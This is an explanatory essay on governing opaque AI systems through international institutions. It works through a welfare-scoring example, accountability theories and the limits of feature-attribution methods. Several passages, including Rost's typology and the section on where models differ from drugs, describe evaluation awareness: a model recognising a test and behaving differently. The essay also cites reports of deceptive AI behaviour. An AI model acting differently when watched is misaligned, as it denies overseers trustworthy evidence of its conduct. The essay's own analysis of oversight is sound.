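# Can opaque AI systems be governed by international institutions, and what would have to be explained?

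## What makes an AI system opaque, and what would overseeing it across borders involve?

An AI system is opaque when an observer cannot trace its outputs to understandable reasons. Today's leading systems are opaque even to the engineers who build them. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The panel found that most states rely on systems they can neither build nor inspect. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the findings, he said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." How far this is true depends on which kind of opacity is meant and what governing would involve.

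Suppose a welfare ministry scores benefit applications with a model trained by a company in another country. A woman applies and receives a low score. The ministry refuses her application, and she asks why.

### How a neural network arrives at a score

The model is a neural network, a program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The ministry first puts her application into numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1: say 0.5 for income, 0.2 for time at her current address and 0.4 for number of children. Each unit in the network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, replacing any negative total with zero. The last unit does the same sum but keeps the minus sign, and its total is the score. A toy network with two units in the middle, A and B, might look like this:

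- A = (2 × income) − (1 × address) + (0.5 × children)
- B = (−1 × income) + (3 × address) + (1 × children)
- score = (−1 × A) + (0.8 × B)

For this applicant A comes to 1.0, B to 0.5 and the score to −0.6. The ministry refuses anyone below zero.

The system has eight weights, and anyone can redo the sums. Yet no single weight shows how much time at an address counts, because its effect depends on the rest of the form. Raising that input by 0.1 raises the woman's score by 0.34. For a richer applicant with the same number of children, an income of 1.0 and an address figure of 0, unit B outputs zero, and the same increase raises the score by only 0.1. Even a perfect account of the arithmetic would not explain why time at an address should bear on the woman's need for money at all, which she probably wants to know.

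Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody chose them with a reason in mind. Engineers run past cases through the network, and a program compares each output with the recorded answer and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs fit the records. If past caseworkers were harsh on people who had just moved, the weights will tend to reproduce that harshness, even though no line of code specifies it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives a well-known case from image recognition, in which models labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background, although no programmer had written a rule about snow.

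Large language models, which produce text, work on the same principle with hundreds of billions of weights or more. The software cuts a text into small pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The network then computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The choice is usually partly random, so the same application could get a different answer on a second run. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A ministry might well buy a welfare tool that runs on one.

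At that size, having the numbers helps very little. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), in discussing how victims could prove what caused their harm, points out that experts can have the source code, the architecture, the trained weights and all the data, and still find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity (why this network gave this output) from learning opacity (why training produced this network). It traces learning opacity partly to features that neural networks share with complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to small initial differences. If that is right, an explanation of last year's model may not apply to this year's, even if the company trained both in much the same way.

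### Three sources of opacity and three remedies

The arithmetic is only one source of the opacity the applicant faces. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources, a division later writers have used widely. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason.

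When a system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, the remedy is disclosure. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a simple statistical model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, but trade-secret law prevents this. Companies defend such secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy the system and applicants would learn to game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both dangers can be real but argue that companies can use the same claims to hide bias or corner-cutting. They propose starting with facts that give away no secrets, above all error rates. The ministry could publish how often it wrongly refuses or wrongly pays people in each group without revealing the model's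 weights. Some secrecy is probably justified, since full disclosure can also help hackers reconstruct a model or the personal data used to train it.

To address technical illiteracy, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends stronger teaching of computational thinking and independent experts to advise the people whom algorithms affect. Governments need expertise too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Without such staff, a ministry might gain little even from complete access to a company's files.

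A system can be opaque because it is complex, even when its files are open and its readers are competent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this to scale, because people who could in principle understand a network cannot in practice work through so many nodes and connections. The remedy for this kind of opacity is research into methods that reduce the computation to something a person can follow. The ministry could also use a simpler model. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a meeting that the research programme AI Singapore convened, mentions decision trees, which are easy to explain though often less accurate.

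Burrell distinguished the forms of opacity, Rost reports, because people must recognise which form they face to choose the right intervention. Confusing the forms can help a company that prefers not to publish its error rates. It can point to the difficulty of explaining neural networks, although that difficulty doesn't affect whether it can count errors. Cofone and Strandburg consider the importance of technical opacity "often overstated" because much can be disclosed about even the most inscrutable model.

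The scheme may need another form of opacity for the newest systems. Rost adds one that arises when a model detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour, so that opening the files does not show how it will behave in use. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Rost offers the wider typology as a hypothesis, based on six cases rated by one person.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

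Five words recur in laws and proposals, often as if they were interchangeable. Applied to the refused benefit, they come apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the refused benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | The capacity to give a particular audience accurate and usable reasons for a system's output or behaviour | The ministry can tell the woman that her recent move tipped the score, in words she can use in an appeal |
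| Interpretability | The study of a model's internal workings, meant to show how it computes what it computes | Researchers find the units that respond to a recent move and trace how they lower the score |
| Transparency | Disclosure of facts about a system and its maker, such as training data, test results and incidents | The company publishes which records it trained the model on and how often the model errs |
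| Auditability | The property of leaving enough records and allowing enough access for an outsider to check claims about a system | An outsider can rerun her application on the same version of the model and compare the scores |
| Verification | Checking that a state or company is doing what it has agreed to do | Inspectors confirm that a caseworker reviews every refusal, as the ministry promised |

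A company can be transparent about its AI systems without explaining any particular decision. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* describes a voluntary reporting framework from the G7 group of large economies, under which 20 organisations in seven countries had filed standardised accounts of how they identify risks, run tests and handle incidents. An official could read all 20 accounts without learning why one woman lost her benefit. Interpretability doesn't guarantee explainability either, because a correct map of the units involved in the decision would be useless to her. Some writers treat explainability as a part of transparency, but Chen keeps them separate, arguing that openness about a whole system and the reasoning behind one outcome serve different purposes.

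An outside auditor's level of access determines what they can check. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The auditor could resubmit the woman's application with a longer time at the address and see whether the score changed. White-box access lets an auditor inspect and run experiments on the model's weights and internal activity, which they would need to do to look for the units that respond to a change of address.

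Explanations come in several kinds. Feature attribution assigns each input, such as income or address, a share of the credit for an output. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Either can be wrong, and faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. Suppose the welfare model writes that her income is above the limit when her address tipped the score. The explanation is clear but unfaithful, and she will spend her appeal arguing about the wrong thing. Usage varies on whether chain of thought counts as an interpretability method. The UN panel lists it as one, while warning that the written reasoning has to be faithful, but strictly it is one more output of the model and gives no direct view of the inside.

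### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The woman wants a reason for one decision, in plain language and before the deadline for an appeal. She needs to know whether the ministry had her facts right, what counted against her, whether she can change it, and which person can review the decision. In a similar example from Chen, a bank refuses Alice a loan without explaining why. Alice cannot improve her next application, and if bias in the training data caused the refusal, it goes on to hurt other applicants. Chen calls what Alice lacks a local explanation, an account of the model's behaviour in a single instance.

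A domestic regulator has to consider thousands of such cases and wants what Chen calls a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves across all of them. Its questions are legal: whether the ministry discriminates, whether it follows the statute, and who is responsible for the errors. The regulator can also use patterns as grounds to investigate further. Under Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, strong disparities in errors between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the ministry or its supplier would have to rebut it.

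The remaining audience is a foreign government or an international body. It may have little interest in this particular woman, but it wants to know whether the same model would fail in the same way at home, whether the company's safeguards work as described, and whether the company's own government is enforcing what it promised to. It also has to judge how far to trust the explanation, which comes from a party with its own interests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. One government can have more than one role, as the woman's government does here, because it is the domestic authority over its ministry and a foreign government to the company that trained the model.

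### What an international institution might do

A multilateral institution is a body through which three or more states act under agreed rules. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes this as an appeal to begin discussions, while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked states to develop the framework within a year, with independent oversight. He also asked for a shared understanding of emerging risks, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. An institution doing this work, and also providing redress, would have five tasks.

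- Assess the science. Someone has to establish what models can do, how they fail and where researchers disagree, so that governments can argue from the same facts. The UN panel already has a mandate of this kind, to inform policy without prescribing it.
- Set standards. States would agree on what developers must test, record and disclose, and in what form. The panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions, which leaves the ministry to guess what a foreign supplier's test results are worth.
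- Verify compliance. Once a company or a state has accepted a rule, inspectors would check that it keeps the rule. The object might be a promise about testing before release, about security, or about human review of refusals.
- Respond to incidents. An institution could collect reports of failures, warn everyone who uses the same model and coordinate the repair. If the company discovers that its model marks down people who have recently moved, every ministry that bought the model needs to hear of it, in whatever country.
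- Secure redress. People whom a system has wronged may need a decision reversed, money paid or a responsible party named. Xinhua's account of the Bridgetown remarks has nothing on this job, though the UN panel warned that poor transparency and explainability impede "access to justice" and effective remedies. For the woman the difficulty is practical. If the fault lies in the model, the ministry will point to the company, and the company's records are in another country, under another country's law.

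## Does it follow that what cannot be explained cannot be governed?

None of these tasks would be worth attempting if governing a system required being able to explain it. One could easily read that requirement into Guterres's remark of 1 July 2026 that the world cannot govern what it cannot understand. Since today's models are opaque, it would follow that they cannot be governed.

1. Nobody can govern a system without understanding it.
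2. Nobody, including its makers, fully understands why a frontier model produces its outputs.
3. Therefore nobody can govern frontier models, least of all an international body that neither builds nor owns them.

The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises, and Guterres probably meant something looser than tracing outputs to their causes. In that day's press release (United Nations, 2026), he went on to praise the scientific panel's report for giving every government independent science. A government can know what AI systems do and how often they fail without knowing which weights produced a particular answer.

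Guterres has come closer to the black-box worry on other occasions. In December 2024 he told the Security Council that humanity's fate must never be left to the "black box" of an algorithm, but as UN Geneva (2024) reported it, he was arguing for human control over the use of force. In September 2026 he warned the General Assembly that AI was advancing faster than our ability to understand its consequences. Yet according to Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he saw the central threat as a lack of accountability and oversight. He spent that autumn asking states for a framework, so he presumably thought one was possible.

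Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, offers more support for the first premise in *Rational Opacity*, an article the university published in May 2026. He starts from the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people decide with limited information and limited powers of thought. Marwala argues that AI loosens those limits but creates what he calls rational opacity, in which the most consequential decisions in public life come from processes that no regulator, judge or engineer can fully explain. If nobody can say why a system refused someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole, that person has no meaningful way to appeal. But Marwala writes that opacity "erodes" accountability and the rule of law, not that it makes them impossible, and he recommends audits and clearer rules on who is responsible.

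There are two different reasons to accept the first premise. According to the control version of the argument, overseers cannot predict or prevent the behaviour of something they do not understand. According to the legitimacy version, those who exercise power must give reasons that people can contest, and an opaque system provides none. Either problem can occur without the other. A welfare model could be almost perfectly accurate and still leave the refused woman without a reason, while a caseworker could give her a clear reason for a decision that was plainly wrong.

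### What a drug trial establishes

The control version is false as a general claim if states successfully govern things whose workings they don't understand. Medicine is the usual counterexample. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London used the incompleteness of medical knowledge to argue against a general demand for explainable AI. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) summarises his position as the view that accuracy, backed by empirical evidence, matters most in decisions based on AI.

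A regulator can judge whether a drug works without a theory of what it does in the body. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people at risk of a stroke and randomly assign half to a new drug and half to a dummy pill that looks the same. After a year, 100 people on the dummy pill and 70 people on the drug have had a stroke. Random assignment spreads all other differences roughly evenly between the groups, including differences nobody measured, so only the drug or chance can explain the gap. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap of 30 or more, in either direction, in about 1.6% of such trials. The regulator can conclude that the drug probably prevents about one stroke a year for every 33 people who take it.

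This knowledge covers only one compound at one dose, one outcome, one year, and people like those in the trial. Regulators therefore approve a drug for particular uses, and doctors keep reporting side effects after it goes on sale.

Within those limits, trial evidence can be better than an explanation. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. The explanation was plausible, but a series of clinical trials showed that it was false.

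The welfare ministry could test its scoring model in much the same way. It would randomly assign half of all new applications to the model and half to caseworkers. Reviewers would then check every decision against the benefit rules without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had made it. If the model wrongly refused fewer people than the caseworkers did in every group the ministry cared about, the ministry would have good grounds for using it, and could withdraw it if errors later rose. The ministry would then control the model, in the ordinary sense of the word, without anyone having to examine its internal workings.

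Some writers have gone further, suggesting that if interpretable models are less accurate, preferring them in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. A case reported by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows why the charge is too hasty. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others. In the hospital records, asthmatic patients did die less often, but this was because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. The network would have passed a check against those records, yet using it to decide who could go home would have put asthmatic patients in serious danger.

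A defender of testing can reply that the hospital should have tested the network on the decision it meant to make. That seems right, but somebody first has to notice the mismatch, and one way is to see which factors the model relies on. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) adds that medicine treats some tools differently from pills. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that their users must know how to control.

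### Where a model stops resembling a pill

A tablet sold next year contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial, but a company can change a model's weights, standing instructions or filters at any time, and the new version may behave differently in ways nobody intended. The ministry's error rates would then apply to a model it no longer uses. The ministry could require in the contract that the version stay fixed and pay for a new test before each change, so this problem is more about discipline and money than opacity.

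An unchanged model can also fail when it is used in a new place. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, records the argument that a model's performance can fall sharply in another hospital in the same city because the data there differ, whereas drug-trial results are often said to carry over to ordinary practice. A ministry that buys a model trained on another country's records faces this risk from the start, so it needs its own trial and can't use the supplier's results instead.

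Open-ended use is harder to deal with. The welfare model does one thing, and the benefit rules define what counts as a mistake. A frontier model accepts any request that somebody can type, so testers have no list of uses from which to draw a fair sample, and for many uses nobody agrees on what success would be. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) shows that even a narrow prediction can lack a right answer to test against. When a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

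A drug acts the same way in a trial as at home, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If a model has this ability, called evaluation awareness, good results may show only how it behaves in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would not help. Overseers would have to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, or look inside the model for signs that it had recognised them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, referred in the United Nations release to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" and said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

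Even an honest test of a fixed model could miss rare failures. Suppose none of the 1,000 people on the stroke drug suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a group of 1,000 would have no cases about one time in twenty. Regulators can accept this risk because patients would fall ill one at a time, doctors would report the cases, and the regulator could withdraw the drug. By the same arithmetic, an AI model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At a million requests a day, that would be 300 failures daily.

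Whether 300 failures matter depends on what they are. The ministry can correct wrong welfare scores, but if one failure gives a capable person the missing step towards a biological weapon, waiting for reports of side effects is not an adequate safeguard. The UN panel describes a similar difficulty. Governments want firm proof of a danger before they make rules about it, but the proof may arrive only after they have lost the chance to prevent the harm.

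The control version is therefore wrong about a fixed model with one measurable task, but it becomes more plausible with each of these departures from the drug trial. For frontier models it is at least half right, because overseers can learn a great deal from tests but have no substitute for understanding that is as dependable as a drug trial.

### Officials whose minds nobody can read

Governments also control people without knowing what goes on in their heads. If a caseworker turns down too many people who have recently moved, his supervisor can compare his refusals with those of his colleagues, reopen a sample of files, hear appeals and, if necessary, dismiss him.

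The ministry can compare refusal rates and reopen files whether a person or a model made the decisions, but it cannot deter a model by threatening to dismiss it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that legal deterrence depends on human characteristics, such as the suffering people feel when they lose status, liberty or property. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she saw no way to build an AI system that such threats would affect as they affect a person. Penalties therefore have to fall on the people who make or use the system.

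Supervisors also know roughly how people go wrong, so they design checks for tiredness, prejudice and occasional bribery. Few would think to check whether a network was treating snow as evidence of a wolf. Faults also vary from person to person, so one bad caseworker among 500 affects a small share of applicants, while a single model handling all the applications makes the same mistake in every office.

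### Can the people behind a system answer for it?

Bryson denies that complexity makes accountability impossible. She observes that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, even though the brains of the people who run them are "far more inscrutable" than any system people deliberately build. Societies do this by keeping records of who did what and why. She would require software developers to log who wrote which code and when, which data and hardware they used, and how they tested and monitored the result. If the system caused damage, the developers would be liable unless they could prove they had taken this care. Most enforcement would fall to local prosecutors, but she wants treaties to coordinate it because the companies work across borders. She would also refuse AI systems legal personhood because she thinks companies would use them as shells to escape their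 obligations.

The reversed burden of proof would matter a good deal to the refused applicant. She could never show which weights led to her refusal, but she would not have to, because the company would have to show that it had checked for errors affecting people who had recently moved. The burden of opacity would then fall on the business that chose to sell an opaque product, which might well test more carefully as a result. Guterres made a similar argument at the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because societies held their makers to account. Speaking of military uses, he warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi".

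Bryson's chief example is of limited help here because it involves systems whose behavior could be explained well. She wrote in 2018 that within a week of every fatal driverless-car crash, the world knew what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted its sensors and why it had acted as it did. A log of a language model's inputs and outputs would show what the model did and who had deployed it, but might not reliably show why it did it. The due-diligence rule also has a gap. If nobody knows which test would have revealed a fault, a company can take every customary precaution, prove that it did, and pay nothing. Making companies liable regardless of care would close the gap, though it might keep some useful products off the market.

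Even a perfect liability system would act only after harm had occurred. The legitimacy version concerns the earlier question of whether the ministry has any right to decide people's cases in this way. Lazar, who gives the most careful defence of it, argues that good results alone do not entitle anyone to govern others. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern, and a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they do. Lazar calls this last condition the publicity requirement. He suggests that authorising power exercised in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is.

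One might expect Lazar to conclude that governments may not use opaque models. He explicitly declines to. Citizens do not need a detailed technical account of the model, in his view. They need to know:

- which rules the authority applied and what evidence it used
- whether it treated like cases alike
- whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the outcome
- who made the decisions behind the system, and who authorised them.

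Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent debt notices to thousands of people who had received benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule that, he writes, "it had no business applying".

Robodebt followed a rule that somebody had written down, so disclosure was enough to expose it. Nobody wrote the rule that the welfare model follows. The ministry can publish the rule it intended and count how often the model departs from it, but it can't state the rule the model actually follows. Technical opacity is a bigger problem here than for anything else on Lazar's list. He seems to recognize the difficulty, because he also writes that relying on models that even scientists do not really understand is in tension with a community governing itself.

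In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk argues that officials should have to defend the system as a whole in public, including what they designed it to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains or loses. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict the grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Telling each student how to get a better grade would have hidden that pattern. Once officials explained their aims and design choices, the public could connect those choices to the results, and the head of the exams regulator resigned.

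Pamuk uses the grading algorithm case against Lazar, because the algorithm broke no law and would, she argues, have passed his procedural tests. This may be slightly unfair to him, since he also asks officials to disclose the value judgements in a system's design. She acknowledges that the algorithm did not use machine learning. Still, the questions that forced out the regulator's head concerned human choices, and officials could answer the same questions about a neural network. *Justifiability and AI* likewise treats justifying a system and explaining it as separate goals. Lazar cautions that a justification alone does not show how an authority reached its decision, so the ministry would still have to prove that it decides cases the way it says it does.

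### Does a machine have to explain itself better than a person?

Another reply to the legitimacy version is that its standard is too high. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, suggests that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a similar view from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think algorithms trouble us more than human decision-makers do because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

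*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, develops the claim in detail. A loan officer who turns down an applicant probably couldn't say how much her view of the economy affected her decision. Lawyers who agree to hire a student may each give different reasons. Nobody demands the exact weight of each factor in either case. American credit law requires a lender to state the specific reasons for a refusal, and the firm calls this kind of explanation rationale explainability. It argues that for most decisions made with generative AI, companies can already match what people expect of human decision-makers.

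The firm's own analysis points to a gap in this argument. Debevoise warns that if you ask a language model why it gave an answer, its reply will almost certainly be inaccurate, because the model has no access to how it reaches its decisions. Yet holding the model to the same standard as the loan officer requires it to give the main reasons for a decision. In comparing a machine that scores job applications with a human reviewer, the analysis asks readers to suppose that the machine can name the two factors that weighed most heavily. The dispute is over whether a large model can do this faithfully.

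People do invent reasons after the fact, but a human reason is useful even when it poorly describes what went on in someone's mind. If the caseworker tells the woman that she lost points for moving recently, he has committed himself to that reason. She can show that the rules do not count recent moves, and his supervisor can check whether he treats the next applicant the same way. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, by the philosopher Uwe Peters, rejects the claim that people and AI are equally opaque, because human reasons can regulate conduct. A reason that a model produces commits nobody unless the ministry adopts it as its own.

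Lazar's answer to the parity claim is simpler and probably better. An institution explains a human decision by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide. It does not have to examine the official's private thoughts. Read this way, parity doesn't lower the standard for AI. A ministry that uses a model owes the public the same account it would owe if caseworkers had made the decisions, and it may not use the software's complexity as an excuse.

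### Scale and speed

Marwala grants that human institutions have always been opaque and that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, but he maintains that the change matters. A person can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, with enough persistence, overturn it. He argues that when a biased algorithm is part of a system that makes millions of decisions a day, its scale and speed make ordinary ways of contesting decisions "largely illusory".

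To illustrate his point with invented figures, suppose the ministry decides 10,000 applications a day and wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, and its appeal panel can hear ten cases a day. A hundred people a day then have a good case, but 90 of them join a queue that never gets shorter, and most will give up.

Much of the harm Marwala describes comes from automating decisions faster than anyone can review them, and explaining the model would not fix that. A transparent formula would produce the same queue. Robodebt overwhelmed people with a rule that fits on one line. It would help to have more reviewers and to limit how many cases the ministry may automate until those reviewers are in place.

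Scale can also work in the public's favour. It might take years to notice that one caseworker was harsh on recent movers, because he sees so few of them. A model that makes the same error 100 times a day leaves a clear statistical trace within weeks, and one ruling could reopen every affected file. Opacity makes those files harder to identify. The ministry can find everyone affected by a bad rule in a written formula, but with a neural network it may have to rerun old applications and guess which refusals had the same cause. Marwala's own proposals fit this reading, since he wants regulators to examine the decision process as well as its results, and to use AI to scrutinise AI.

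### The argument that survives

As a general claim, "what cannot be explained cannot be governed" is false. A narrower argument about control holds up better.

1. An overseer who cannot explain a system needs some other reason to believe that it will stay within agreed limits. Usually this means test results that carry over to real use.
2. Results carry over poorly when a model changes often, takes on tasks that nobody listed in advance and may recognise a test.
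3. Some failures would be too severe, or too hard to reverse, for overseers to learn from them afterwards.
4. Where such failures are possible, nobody can responsibly vouch for the model on the strength of outside tests alone.

Better ways of seeing inside models, or tests that models could not recognise as tests, would weaken the argument. Until evaluators have one or the other, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to put such a model to dangerous use.

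A narrower claim about legitimacy also holds. An authority should not let a model decide a person's case unless it can tell her what counted against her, accurately enough that she can dispute it. Otherwise, it could have a caseworker decide the case afresh and give his own reasons, or use a simpler model that people can understand.

Both claims are reasons to restrict what people may do with a model, and restricting a use is a way of governing. A drug regulator can refuse to license a drug without knowing how it works. An international body could likewise recommend limits on the use of a model it cannot explain, but it would then have to find out whether companies and states were respecting them.

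## How far can a large AI model be explained today?

How far anyone can vouch for a frontier model depends partly on how well people understand why it behaves as it does. Researchers have tried estimating how much each input contributed to an output, studying the activity inside the network, and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. All three approaches have produced real results, but they can also produce explanations that are convincing and wrong, which may be worse for an overseer than no explanation.

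### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a common practice among lenders that are legally required to give reasons for refusing someone: they list the inputs that a feature attribution method scored highest. It names two popular tools for this, SHAP and LIME. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among the people who did it.

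To calculate it for a loan, start with a baseline, such as a typical successful applicant. Replace the baseline's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, and note how far the output moves at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order of replacement. A factor's Shapley value is the average movement it causes:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of factors replaced before i, and v is the model's output once those factors have been replaced. Averaging over orders is meant to be fair, because a factor may matter a lot if it is replaced first and hardly at all if it is replaced last.

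Suppose Lender A refuses an applicant only if her income is low and her credit history is short. Lender B refuses her if either is true. A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The baseline is someone with a good income and a long history, whom both lenders accept. The applicant has a low income and a short history, so both refuse her.

| Order of replacement | Lender A (refuses if both hold) | Lender B (refuses if either holds) |
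| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then history | income 0, history 1 | income 1, history 0 |
| History, then income | income 1, history 0 | income 0, history 1 |
| Average | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

The scores are the same for both lenders, but Lender A requires the applicant to fix only one of the two problems, while Lender B requires her to fix both. If she reads "income 0.5, history 0.5" and spends two years raising her income, Lender A will accept her and Lender B will turn her down again.

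A different baseline would change the scores. Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes, half have short histories, and the two are unrelated. If the baseline is the average of that population, each factor scores 0.375 with Lender A and 0.125 with Lender B. The scores now differ between lenders, but the two factors still tie, and a score of 0.125 doesn't show that both need fixing.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of an input's score. The toy welfare network described earlier gave the refused woman an output of −0.6. Against a baseline of zero for every input, her Shapley values are −1.22 for income, +0.52 for time at her address and +0.10 for children, so her time at the address seems to have helped her. Against a baseline identical to her except for an address figure of 0.6, that input receives the whole difference, −1.36, and seems to have hurt her. Both calculations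 are correct but compare her with different people, so a ministry that left the comparison out of its refusal letter could choose whether to blame her recent move or excuse it.

### A proof that the scores can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the lender problem is general. Their theorems cover any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties, which people usually count as advantages.

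Suppose an applicant has only the attributions to tell her whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. Someone who ignored the attributions and guessed "raise" 70% of the time would be right about 70% of the models where more income raises the score and 30% of those where it lowers the score. These two rates add up to 100% however often the person guesses "raise". Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

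This is because a flexible network can respond to inputs differently near the applicant's values than far from them. One network's output might rise with income near her current income, while another's falls. Their outputs near the baseline can differ in a way that offsets this, so that both networks give her the same attributions. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

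Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods can go wrong on average, not just in the worst case, which might be rare. They showed this in a mathematical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated. Scoring the correlated inputs as a group avoids that particular failure.

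The theorems have limits too. Attribution works well for linear models, and the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, is reliable for changes of that size. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In the lender case this takes two extra runs, one with a better income and the old history, and one with a longer history and the old income. Lender A accepts both versions and Lender B refuses both.

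Cheon and colleagues turn this into a score for each feature, the probability that a person could get the result she wants by changing that feature. If she can improve each factor, both factors would score 1 with Lender A and 0 with Lender B. In their lending experiments, standard practice gave consumers "reasons without recourse", meaning features whose change would not have helped. It also gave reasons for some refusals that no change could have reversed.

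An explanation of a credit decision can omit what the applicant would need to change. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), an experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, compared ways of explaining such decisions. In one sample letter, a refused applicant has four debt-collection accounts and one late payment. The version based on feature importance says only that the accounts were "most important" and lowered her chances. Another sample letter, to a successful applicant, gives the rule that applicants are accepted if they have no debt-collection accounts and no late payments. If the same rule applied to the refused applicant, clearing her debts wouldn't be enough because of her late payment, and she couldn't learn that from her letter.

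Attribution is still useful for some purposes. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports "cautious optimism", finding that some tools reliably identified features that mattered for consumer notices and fair-lending checks, even in complex models. No tool was best at every regulatory task. These findings are compatible with the theorems, because establishing that income played a part in a refusal is easier than working out from a score how a higher income would change the decision.

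### What people do with the explanations

*Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) tested whether people can use explanations such as attributions to notice discrimination, and found the explanations unreliable for this purpose.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy, a seemingly neutral input that stands in for it. Explanations helped participants recognise the direct bias but did not significantly change how fair they thought the proxy models were. A welfare reviewer would probably object if "ethnicity" appeared among a model's most influential inputs, but she might well overlook "time at current address", even if it disadvantaged recent immigrants just as much.

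In the same experiment, explanations reduced gender parity in the decisions that participants made with the model's help. Participants seem to have taken on some of the model's bias even though they were better able to see it.

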